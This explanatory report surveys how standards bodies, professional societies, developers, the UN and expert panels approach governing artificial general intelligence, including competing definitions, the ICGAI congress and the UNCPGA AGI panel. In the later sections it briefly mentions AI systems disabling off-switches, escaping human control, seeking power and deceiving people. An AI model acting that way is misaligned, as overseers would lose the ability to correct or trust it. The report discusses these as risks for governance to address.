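# Governing artificial general intelligence across standards bodies, professional societies, industry, education, media and the United Nations

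## What each kind of body can do about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and no single institution governs their work. The United Nations can convene states. Standards bodies publish technical specifications, and professional societies write codes of conduct for engineers. Universities and schools decide what people learn about AI, and news organisations influence what the public believes about it. Nearly all of these institutions are older than the current technology, and most of what they have issued concerns AI in general rather than AGI. How much they can do about AGI depends on how it is defined, who takes part in a decision and whom the decision binds.

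### Rival definitions of AGI

Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of AGI, partly because many of the proposed definitions come from the companies building the systems, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). The best known is in the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic standard is loose because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

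The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets a much lower bar in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary it publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under the vocabulary's entry, as reproduced in the *Vocabulary of natural language processing* from the French terminology database Loterre, a system counts as AGI if it handles many kinds of task with "a satisfactory level of performance". This definition does not compare the system with people. According to a note to the entry, others often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can.

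ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of AI tests, focuses on learning instead of output. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. On a plain reading of the ISO/IEC wording it does, since OpenAI says it can analyse scientific data, build websites, and install and test software. This is an inference from the text, not a ruling by either organisation. Several earlier chatbots would probably also qualify on that reading.

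Even people inside OpenAI dispute whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI under the Charter definition. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that days earlier the chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". The launch materials contain no formal claim that Astra is AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra's published scores are 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests automating multi-step workflows, but neither shows whether it outperforms people at most paid work.

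ARC Prize tested Astra and declined to call it AGI. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and counts the actions it needs. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with an interface that is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with an interface that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and in that setting it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. By this test's measure of efficiency, then, Astra has caught up with people. ARC Prize declined to call it AGI because the games have closed, deterministic rules, while the definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, which is a far larger set. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*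 quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as saying there is a lack of evidence to call this AGI "yet".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn "human-level" into a number. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on test results. It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and gives each ability a weight of 10 per cent, so a total of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 reached 27 per cent and GPT-5 reached 57 per cent, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep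 learning new information. Under this weighting, a system with that gap cannot pass 90 per cent. Both scores are older than Astra, and the project's website lists no others. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced after Astra's launch that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the paper's 33 authors, objected that Huang had not said what he meant by AGI and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports.

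More evidence about Astra might narrow some of these disagreements but would not remove them, because the definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows this more systematically by testing one claim against five families of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the family that measures task performance. It failed under three others, and under the economic family it could not be settled without evidence that the systems replace human labour. One author did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has yet repeated it independently. The paper's list of questions to ask about any definition is more useful for governance: who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets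 it, who checks from outside, and who may revise it. Nobody yet has generally recognised authority to certify that a system is AGI.

The definition of AGI matters more when a contract or treaty duty begins at AGI's arrival, because somebody then has to decide when it has arrived. Legislators have largely avoided the problem by regulating other categories. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. A regulator can count operations without having to define intelligence. The European Union's AI Act also avoids the term, with rules for "general-purpose" AI instead. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in The Dispatch, argues that nobody knows how to define AGI and that policymakers must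 weigh the risks anyway. That seems right for precautions, but it does not help a body that has to specify in a legal text when a duty begins.

### Multilateral and multistakeholder processes

In a multilateral process, only states decide, though they may hear from others. A multistakeholder process gives companies, experts and civil society a part alongside governments. This difference largely determines what each process can produce. States can make treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, but when they decide by consensus, a few can block the rest. In 2018, the United States and Russia were among the states that blocked formal negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*). A multistakeholder process can bring in the people who build the technology without waiting for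 a treaty. It usually produces advice, principles or voluntary commitments, which lawyers call soft law because they are not legally enforceable by themselves.

The internet is the most cited precedent, and it contains both arrangements. At the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, governments argued over who should control the internet's naming system. They did not agree to hand it to an intergovernmental body, but they did create a forum for discussion. The Tunis Agenda of November 2005 gave the UN Secretary-General a mandate to convene the Internet Governance Forum, which first met in October 2006, according to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). The Secretary-General appoints the advisory group that plans the forum's annual programme. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society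 all attend, and their conclusions are not binding.

Since 2023 the forum has also hosted the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a working group open to anyone. It has published recommendations on liability, labour, the environment and the compatibility of national rules. AGI was not among its themes in 2023 or 2024.

Other bodies did the operational work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is open to any engineer, writes the protocols that let networks exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names through contracts with the companies that sell and register them. Neither needed a treaty to act. Manufacturers adopt IETF protocols because equipment that departs from them may fail to connect to the rest of the network.

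AGI lacks that mechanism, which is the main weakness of the analogy. If a company ignores a voluntary safety standard, its model runs just as well. Pressure to comply has to come from a law, a customer, an insurer or the company's own judgement.

### The actors and their powers

The table below shows each kind of body's members, its instruments, the reach of those instruments and its funding sources. Most entries are simplified. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for instance, is both a UN agency and a standards body.

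| Body | Members | What it can issue | Whom that binds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states, one vote each | Resolutions; new panels and forums; treaty texts | Resolutions are mostly recommendations to states; treaties bind the states that ratify them | Member states |
| UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | States | Recommendations, such as the one of 2021 on AI ethics; conventions | Recommendations bind nobody in law; conventions bind the states that ratify them | Member states and donors |
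| ITU | States, with companies and universities as non-voting members | Technical standards, which it calls recommendations; radio regulations | Standards are voluntary; radio regulations bind member states | Member states; fees from companies and universities |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies and committees, one for each country | International standards | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them | Members' dues; sales of standards |
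| IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) | Individual engineers and scientists; companies can join its standards arm | Technical standards; a code of ethics; journals and conferences | Standards are voluntary, as at ISO; the code binds members | Publications, conferences, dues, sales of standards |
| ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) | Individual computing professionals, researchers and students | A code of ethics; model curricula; policy advice | The code binds members, whom ACM can expel; universities may ignore the curricula | Publications, conferences, dues |
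| IFIP (International Federation for Information Processing) | National and regional computing societies | A code of ethics; conferences; advice | Societies that choose to adopt the code | Societies' dues; conferences and publications |
| Frontier developers | Companies, under their owners and boards | Safety policies; decisions on training and release; terms of use | The company itself, and its customers by contract | Investors and customers |
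| Educators | Ministries, universities, schools, teachers | Curricula, degrees, teaching materials | Their own students and staff | Taxpayers, fees, donors |
| News media | Publishers, broadcasters, journalists | Reporting; editorial codes; labels on synthetic content | Their own staff | Readers, advertisers, public funding |

IEEE represents a profession, as ACM does, but through the IEEE Standards Association it also writes technical standards that a company can build to and a buyer can demand. ACM and IFIP mainly issue codes, curricula and advice. IEEE's early work on AI ethics used both of its roles. Its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems brought together hundreds of people, including non-members, to write a set of principles, and IEEE then set up working groups to develop standards from those discussions, as Daly and colleagues describe. A code applies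 to individual engineers and a standard can apply to the product, but neither binds a company that declines to adopt it.

Few of these instruments mention AGI. An inventory in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes work by ITU, ISO/IEC, the IEEE Standards Association, UNESCO and the OECD, but all of those entries concern AI in general and none has AGI in its title. The clearest exception is the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, which has no binding authority. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, who directs Japan's AI safety institute. The council issued five papers between October 2025 and July 2026, including two on international collaboration. The Forum is funded by its member corporations, as Daly and colleagues note, which is relevant when reading its recommendations to governments.

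Frontier developers, by contrast, need nobody's consent to act on their own systems, but they can abandon their promises if their intentions change. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter does not appoint an outside body to judge when that point has come. The company can also change its emphasis when it likes. In 2026 Altman published new principles that give AGI less prominence (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026).

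*A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) treats governments, corporations and citizens as dependent on one another for this reason. It argues that ethical principles are not put into practice without a governing structure, and that companies hesitate to accept a binding one. It adds that relying on citizens alone to apply pressure would be unrealistic, and even unfair, since most people know little about the risks. Teaching and journalism can inform people, but only over years. Legislatures can impose binding rules on developers, as California's has begun to do, but only within their own jurisdiction.

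OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, over safety concerns, and no other body in the table could have made that decision. The UN General Assembly has the best claim to speak for everyone, but it has no access to the model. Standards committees, professional societies and the developers' own laboratories hold much of the technical knowledge needed to judge such a system. Schools and news organisations reach the public, who would live with the result. Coordination is hard because legitimacy, technical knowledge, control of the systems and public reach belong mostly to different bodies, none of which can instruct the others.

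## The International Congress for the Governance of AI

The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) was an attempt to bring these institutions together. It grew out of a proposal by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. They hoped the congress would lead to a small permanent committee that would connect the bodies already working on AI governance, but did not expect the congress itself to govern AI. The organisers planned a three-day meeting in Prague in April 2020. Because of the pandemic, they held only two online sessions, in March and April 2021, and these did not lead to a committee.

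### The governance coordinating committee

Wallach and Marchant (2013) proposed a coordinating committee for each emerging technology in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*. They expected non-governmental groups to write many voluntary rules alongside official regulation, and thought somebody should keep track of them all. Marchant and Wallach (2015) compared this role to an orchestra conductor's in *Coordinating technology governance*, an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The article also cites a US presidential commission that had wanted a similar body for synthetic biology.

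*An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) sets out what the committee would do for AI. It would collect every significant programme and proposal for governing AI in one place and look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. It would warn of new problems that no programme covered, and score existing programmes against their own goals. It would also bring together the parties to a particular problem and try to negotiate an agreement. If two standards bodies were writing incompatible safety tests for the same kind of system, the committee could point out the conflict and invite both to a meeting, but it could not order either to change its test.

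Companies, civil society groups, governments and standards bodies would take part. Wallach and Marchant first designed the committee for the United States, but by 2018 they wanted a global one with national or regional counterparts. The global committee would recommend good practice, which the regional committees could adapt. Its recommendations would help countries that cannot write their own rules.

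They preferred this arrangement to a new regulator mainly because of speed and scope. In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*, Wallach and Marchant (2019) argue that lawmaking is too slow to have suitable rules ready when fast-moving technologies begin to affect society. AI also raises problems, from privacy to military use, that no single agency or country has the power to cover. A professional body can revise its code faster than a parliament can amend a statute, and the code can apply across borders. In slides for a 2013 talk, Marchant and Wallach described the committee as "mandated to avoid regulation where possible". They later softened their position, accepting, for example, that only an international decision could settle whether to restrict autonomous weapons by treaty.

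Several other scholars had proposed the main alternative, a specialised international agency. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) contrasts that option with decentralised ones, including coordinating committees and global standards. A committee could start work without a treaty, unlike an agency with legal powers. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, also sees a role for non-governmental bodies in coordinating national policies and convening talks on AI risks.

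### Whether developers could ignore it

An AI developer could ignore such a committee, as it can ignore other soft law. Wallach and Marchant concede that direct enforcement is difficult, but argue that other institutions can withhold something a developer needs unless it complies, and that the committee could coordinate those institutions.

Liability insurers, for example, became wary of covering products with unknown and potentially unlimited risks after their experience with asbestos. They increasingly require companies that handle nanomaterials to adopt a risk management programme, which often includes a commitment to follow a voluntary standard or code. Insurers could ask the same of AI companies. Research funders could attach similar conditions to grants, and journals could refuse papers that breach a professional code. Governments and large companies could also require the AI they buy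 to meet a standard. Companies that don't meet ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, already lose access to some large buyers, although nobody punishes them directly.

The law also provides some indirect enforcement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it treats breaking a public commitment as deception. The FTC could therefore act against a company that signed a voluntary code of practice and then broke it. After an injury, a court could also use a widely accepted standard to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care.

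These methods would put some pressure on companies that sell AI products, but much less on a company deciding whether to train a more capable model. The FTC can hold a company only to promises it has made, so a developer can avoid this risk by promising nothing. A court usually cannot act until someone has been harmed. Journals and grant-makers have more influence over universities than over companies that raise money from investors, and the richest developers might choose to go without insurance. Procurement is probably the strongest of these pressures because governments are large customers, but it applies to products on sale, and a developer can use a model internally without selling it. The committee would not control any of these decisions.

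### From Prague to two online sessions

On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Wallach said the congress came about because the committee model "wasn't being taken up". He and Marchant had proposed in their 2018 paper that delegates to the congress write preliminary guidelines on algorithms whose workings are not fully transparent, including what tests the algorithms must pass before use and where they should not be used. *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a report by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, recommended that industry leaders, governments, international bodies and AI laboratories convene the congress by November 2019.

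Wallach organised it with Jim Clark, the founder of the World Technology Network, which gives awards for innovation, and with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a non-profit in New York. Clark recalls in *Catalyzing Cooperation*, the Carnegie Council's transcript of the first online session, that the organisers held planning meetings during the UN General Assembly in 2018 and 2019. The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore offered to host the congress, but the organisers chose the National Museum in Prague and planned it for 16 to 18 April 2020.

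Experts met before the congress to draft proposals. Stanford University hosted 20 to 25 people from governments, universities, Microsoft and Google, who produced the main proposal, a Global Governance Network for AI. Wallach described it as a way for governments and large technology companies to cooperate with the people whose lives AI affects. Other groups met in Delhi and London. In February 2020, European Commission officials met experts from member states and civil society in Brussels at a workshop that the Prague company GoodAI helped to organise. According to GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020), participants suggested combining the enforceability of hard law with the flexibility of soft law. They preferred outside standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE to industry self-regulation, which they thought often failed.

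ICGAI's list of partners included IEEE, the City of Prague, the consultancy PwC, several universities and the Club of Madrid, a group of former presidents and prime ministers. The list did not include the OECD, any UN body or any frontier AI developer, although a UN official and people who worked with the OECD spoke at the online sessions.

The organisers called off the Prague meeting six weeks before it was due to open. They hoped to hold it in May 2021 instead, according to the World Technology Network, but eventually moved it online. ICGAI's *Events* page lists only two sessions, on 23 March and 13 April 2021, although Digital Watch (2021), which tracks digital policy events, also gave dates of 13 to 15 May for an online meeting.

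After the congress moved online, speakers mostly gave short talks, several of them recorded in advance, and the participants adopted no guidelines. Wallach regretted that they were "limited to making presentations and not sitting together".

### What the speakers recommended

The speakers disagreed about whether AI needed a new international body. Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He hoped states would create it faster than the nuclear agency, which took from 1946 to 1957. In the transcript of the second session, the Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), Amandeep Singh Gill, who had led UN talks on autonomous weapons, argues that agreement will become harder as digital power spreads beyond the United States and China. He says diplomats should work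 on a flexible set of norms instead of treaties. Xue Lan, who chaired China's expert committee on AI governance, opposed small groups of countries that exclude important AI developers, and wanted the discussion held at the UN.

The UN Secretary-General already planned an advisory body that would include companies and civil society alongside governments. Wallach said it looked very similar to the Global Governance Network. He left open whether the UN could make it effective or whether somebody would have to create another body. Christina Colclough, a specialist in workers' rights, gave a reason for doubt. She sat on the board of the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 countries had launched in 2020, and reported resistance to any commitment to joint regulation.

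There was more agreement about inclusion. Danit Gal, a researcher at Cambridge, said that many initiatives begin with like-minded countries and expect others to accept what those countries have agreed. Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, added that the language of the proceedings and the cost of regular attendance keep many communities out. Wallach raised the idea of affected groups electing their own representatives to international bodies, so that those in power would not choose who speaks for everyone else.

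Beeban Kidron, who chairs the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation, described how it consulted more than 700 children in 27 countries through 69 workshops while drafting UN guidance on children's rights online. Cordel Green, the head of Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, wanted to go further and give young people a real part in decisions. Consultation on this scale takes money and time, which would be a problem for a committee with no assured budget.

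The sessions were less inclusive than the organisers had intended. Wallach acknowledged that they had no young speakers and lacked the panel of AI researchers planned for Prague, which would have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nobody from a frontier developer spoke either. Two PwC consultants presented the corporate view, and one of them, Maria Axente, said she was confident that companies would accept more of the social costs of AI.

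AGI did not come up in either session. Speakers discussed bias, surveillance, children's data and autonomous weapons. Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, urged them to consider the long-term effects of AI on the next generation rather than "long-term AI". Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, had been a main speaker at the Brussels workshop, but GoodAI's report of it does not mention AGI. Wallach and Marchant's 2018 paper lists existential risk among its concerns but does not develop the point. A committee based on their model could have taken up AGI, but the people planning it were mainly concerned with systems already in use.

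### After the congress

ICGAI describes itself as an initiative that ran from 2018 to 2021, with the Global Governance Network as its main proposal. Its organisers supported the UN plan for an advisory body and did not set up a standing committee of their own. They had always thought a new international mechanism would probably lack enforcement authority at first.

In July 2023, the Carnegie Council (2023) published a plan for a global AI observatory that would offer governments model laws and write an annual report on AI, with forecasts for the next two to three years. That September, in the Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), Wallach and his colleague Anja Kaspersen recommended to Gill, by then the UN's technology envoy, that an observatory be created immediately. The Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* describes three workshops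 that the Council and the IEEE Standards Association held that summer to break down the broad functions of soft law into specific tasks. Ten years after Wallach and Marchant's first proposal, its supporters were still working out what an international body should do. The UN has since created its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

A committee without authority could still do useful work, such as cataloguing rules and finding gaps, with a small staff. Existing bodies can already do some of this, as ITU does in its annual report on AI governance. Scoring other organisations' programmes would be harder. Wallach and Marchant recognised that institutions compete with one another and will avoid a committee that seems likely to take over their ideas or authority. They proposed that the committee support these institutions and offer services they cannot provide alone. But an organisation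 may not want help from a committee that also gives its programme a poor score.

Funding could create a similar conflict. Wallach and Marchant said that the parties should negotiate who would pay for the committee, who would hire its staff and whether governments would have a role. If AI companies paid, the committee would have to judge its own funders. If governments paid, those with the largest AI industries could threaten to withdraw. ICGAI relied almost entirely on volunteers, including about 50 experts who helped develop proposals for Prague.

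The pandemic prevented the Prague meeting, but it does not explain why no committee appeared later, when travel had resumed and governments were paying much more attention to AI. Competition may be part of the reason. According to ICGAI's own account, other significant initiatives had entered the field since 2018. They made coordination more necessary, but they also gave governments and funders other bodies to support.

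## The AGI panel convened by former General Assembly presidents

In 2024, a group of former presidents of the UN General Assembly decided to convene a panel of experts on AGI. The panel was told to concentrate on systems that nobody had built yet, whereas ICGAI's speakers had discussed AI already in use. In May 2025, it published a report asking the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four measures there: an observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether to create an agency. A year later, the panel's chair was still looking for states to request the session.

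The chair, Jerome Glenn, runs the Millennium Project, a US non-profit that studies the future through a network of national groups. The project began its own study of AGI governance in 2022, and several of the panel's proposals first appeared in that study.

### Twenty-two questions and seven models

In phase 1 of the study, the project's steering committee wrote 22 questions about how AGI might emerge, how to align it with human values, and how to govern and control it. They included what enforcement powers an AGI treaty would need and whether attempts to govern AGI might backfire. The committee defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new and complex problems about as well as people or better. This is stricter than most definitions because it excludes any system that cannot change its own code.

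The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition* (2023) presents the views of 55 experts and leaders from the United States, China, Russia, Canada, the UK and the European Union, including Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Some gave interviews or sent written answers. For others, the project collected statements they had already made online. Altman's entry, for instance, credits YouTube and OpenAI's blog. Six of the 55 are anonymous, five of them at Chinese or Russian institutions. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this phase.

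Glenn later gave a simpler account in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), describing Altman, Gates and Musk as experts "who address 22 key questions". That description overstates the involvement of anyone whose answers came from old interviews and blog posts, and being listed does not show that someone supports a UN agency or a treaty.

The answers also differed widely. Hinton thought general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and would not rule out five. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, favoured a limit on the number of operations a developer may use in training, because auditors can measure that number. Ben Goertzel, who runs the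 AI company SingularityNET, thought that who owns AGI would matter more than how governments regulate it.

The project also listed seven models for governing AGI, which Glenn had drawn up in a paper for the European Commission. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) gives a weakness for each.

| Model | Weakness, according to the project |
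|---|---|
| An agency with enforcement powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Easy to understand, but probably too static to manage AGI |
| A scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, working alongside treaties | This approach has not produced a governance system for climate change |
| An online system showing in real time which AGIs have passed audits and hold licences | Useful to anyone choosing an AGI, but nobody has shown that information alone could govern the technology |
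| Global coordinating committees, with enforcement through national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Developers would have too many ways to avoid meeting standards |
| UN, ISO or IEEE standards for auditing and licensing | Would influence purchases, but needs an international agreement that all countries ratify |
| Separate tasks for existing bodies such as ITU, the WTO and the World Intellectual Property Organization | Likely to happen in part, but would not cover every AGI system |
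| A decentralised, semi-autonomous "TransInstitution", the project's term for a new kind of multistakeholder body | Possibly the most effective, but the hardest to set up because the idea is new |

Wallach and Marchant proposed the coordinating committees, and the project's doubt about them seems right for the reasons that apply to soft law generally. The project's objection to standards is too broad. Buyers can insist on a standard without any treaty, as they do with ISO 9000, so a standard could affect AGI products long before every country had ratified an agreement. The objection is stronger for licensing, since a developer that fails to get a licence in one country could move to another.

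### The Real-Time Delphi

In Phase 2, the project asked a larger group to rate specific rules. It used a Real-Time Delphi, a single online questionnaire that participants can return to as often as they like to read other people's comments and change their own answers until the deadline. In a traditional Delphi study, organisers question experts in several rounds and base each questionnaire on the results of the previous one. The project kept its questionnaire open from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

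According to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. Respondents rated 41 possible requirements for AGI, its developers, governments and the UN, and the project published the percentage who gave each requirement 9 or 10 out of 10.

The highest figure, 75 per cent, was for a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or otherwise prevent people from intervening. A rule that an AGI must always identify itself as AI followed with 74 per cent. The lowest, 28 per cent, was for a proposal that a UN agency learn from the ways states verify treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A low figure does not necessarily mean opposition, because it excludes respondents who gave the proposal 8 out of 10.

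Respondents agreed more readily on how an AGI should behave than on who should check it. Only 39 per cent gave top marks to national licensing, 47 per cent to unannounced inspections and 40 per cent to letting a UN agency examine an AGI's code. Compliance with a possible UN convention received top marks from 57 per cent. But 60 per cent also gave top marks to Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, although one participant objected that Asimov himself repeatedly showed how inadequate the laws were. Some respondents probably rated rules more on how attractive they sounded than on whether anyone could apply them.

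Participants also rated how effective five models of global governance would be. The final column below is calculated from the project's published counts.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| Multistakeholder body that uses narrow AI systems to help it monitor AGI | 51% | 20% |
| UN AGI agency, with some tasks for ITU, the WTO and the UN Development Programme | 47% | 24% |
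| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

Between 179 and 190 people rated each model, and no model had broad support. The multistakeholder body came first, with 90 people rating it high or very high, compared with 85 for the UN agency. Supervised computing centres divided people most, with some participants worried about lost profits and others about creating a single target for hackers.

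The respondents are also not a random sample of any profession or population, because the project recruited through its own national groups and contacts. Men made up 76 per cent of those who stated their gender. Of all participants, 39 per cent came from Europe, 17 per cent from Asia and 3 per cent from Africa. The list of names includes academics, consultants, international lawyers, two science fiction authors and Glenn himself, but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Glenn's Club of Rome article gives 47 countries instead of 65, perhaps because it counts only people who answered. The study is more useful as a collection of ideas and objections than as a measure of expert opinion.

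### How the panel came about

In September 2024, the Millennium Project and two other organisations sent an open letter to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024) has 230 signatories from politics, business and universities. The signatories asked for a special session of the Assembly to pass a resolution creating a "committee of the willing", which would draft a UN convention on AI. One section of the convention would cover narrow AI and another would cover AGI, and the convention could lead to a specialised agency.

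The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents dating from 1992, took up AGI at its 2024 meeting in Seoul. Its members know the UN well and can speak to its senior officials, but the Council has no vote in the Assembly and cannot commit the UN to anything. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nevertheless attributed the panel's warning to the United Nations.

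David Wood, who co-chairs the project's UK group, reproduces the Seoul mandate in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on his blog, dw2. The Council told the panel to build on existing work by UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and others without duplicating it, and to focus on AGI "that has not yet been achieved". It also told the panel to stress the urgency of the issue, so the report's call for urgent action is weaker evidence than the same call from a panel free to conclude that there was plenty of time.

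The panel had nine members: Glenn, Russell, Tallinn, Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Xue Lan of China, Renan Araujo of Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) describes them as international experts and gives their countries, but does not present any of them as speaking for a government or employer. Xue, who had also spoken at ICGAI, did not commit China to the panel's proposals by joining.

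Many of the members already had connections with the project or its funders. Todorova heads the project's Bulgarian group, and Bengio, Russell and Tallinn were among the 55 people in phase 1. Villalobos leads work on a draft AI treaty at the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for phase 1. No member represented a frontier developer or came from Africa. These choices gave the panel considerable expertise in AGI risk, but its agreement is weak evidence of what a more varied group would have concluded.

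### The report's case for acting early

The panel presented its report to the Council (UNCPGA) in Bratislava in April 2025. The Council submitted it to the President of the General Assembly, then released it on 28 May. The report (UNCPGA, 2025) uses AGI in its usual sense. This definition, unlike those in the Seoul mandate and the project's earlier study, does not require a system to edit its own code.

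The members agreed that AGI "might well be developed within 5 Years", according to slides published by The Millennium Project (2025). Their reasons included scaling laws (the observed patterns by which AI improves with more computing power and data), unprecedented investment in AI, and the leading laboratories' stated aim of building AGI. Russell's earlier estimate had been much longer, so either he had changed his mind since phase 1 or "might well" covers a wide range of probabilities.

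The report sets out six consequences of failing to act. People might permanently lose control of AGI systems. States and terrorists might use the systems to build weapons of mass destruction. Attackers could disable power grids and financial systems. A few countries or companies could gain economic dominance, which could lead to mass unemployment and political instability. The panel treats existential risk separately, including the possibility that AGI systems seek power for themselves. The last consequence is the loss of benefits such as new medical treatments and an end to poverty.

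### The session, the observatory and certification

The panel's first request was for a General Assembly session on AGI, where states would consider its other proposals. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states requests one. A session would not directly bind companies or standards bodies, although they could give evidence. Its main value would be political, because governments would have to prepare a position on AGI and state it in public.

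A Global AGI Observatory would track research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings about AI security. The panel wanted it to draw on the UN's new scientific panel and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. The Carnegie Council's proposed observatory, by contrast, would have covered AI in general.

Standards bodies would need to help define progress towards AGI so that the observatory could compare different companies' systems. Glenn points to capability indicators that the OECD announced in June 2025 in his slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*. Companies would need to supply test results and information about unreleased models, but the panel did not propose a duty to report. If companies refused, the observatory would have to rely on what they publish, and its warnings could come after a system had been built.

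Certification would demand the most from standards bodies. The panel wanted an international system to identify good practice and certify the security, development and use of AGI. According to Glenn's slides, this includes verifying that an AGI is aligned with human values, remains under control and does not deceive people. A certification scheme needs a written standard with testable requirements, and organisations qualified to test them. Companies would have to let outsiders examine their models, security and probably training methods.

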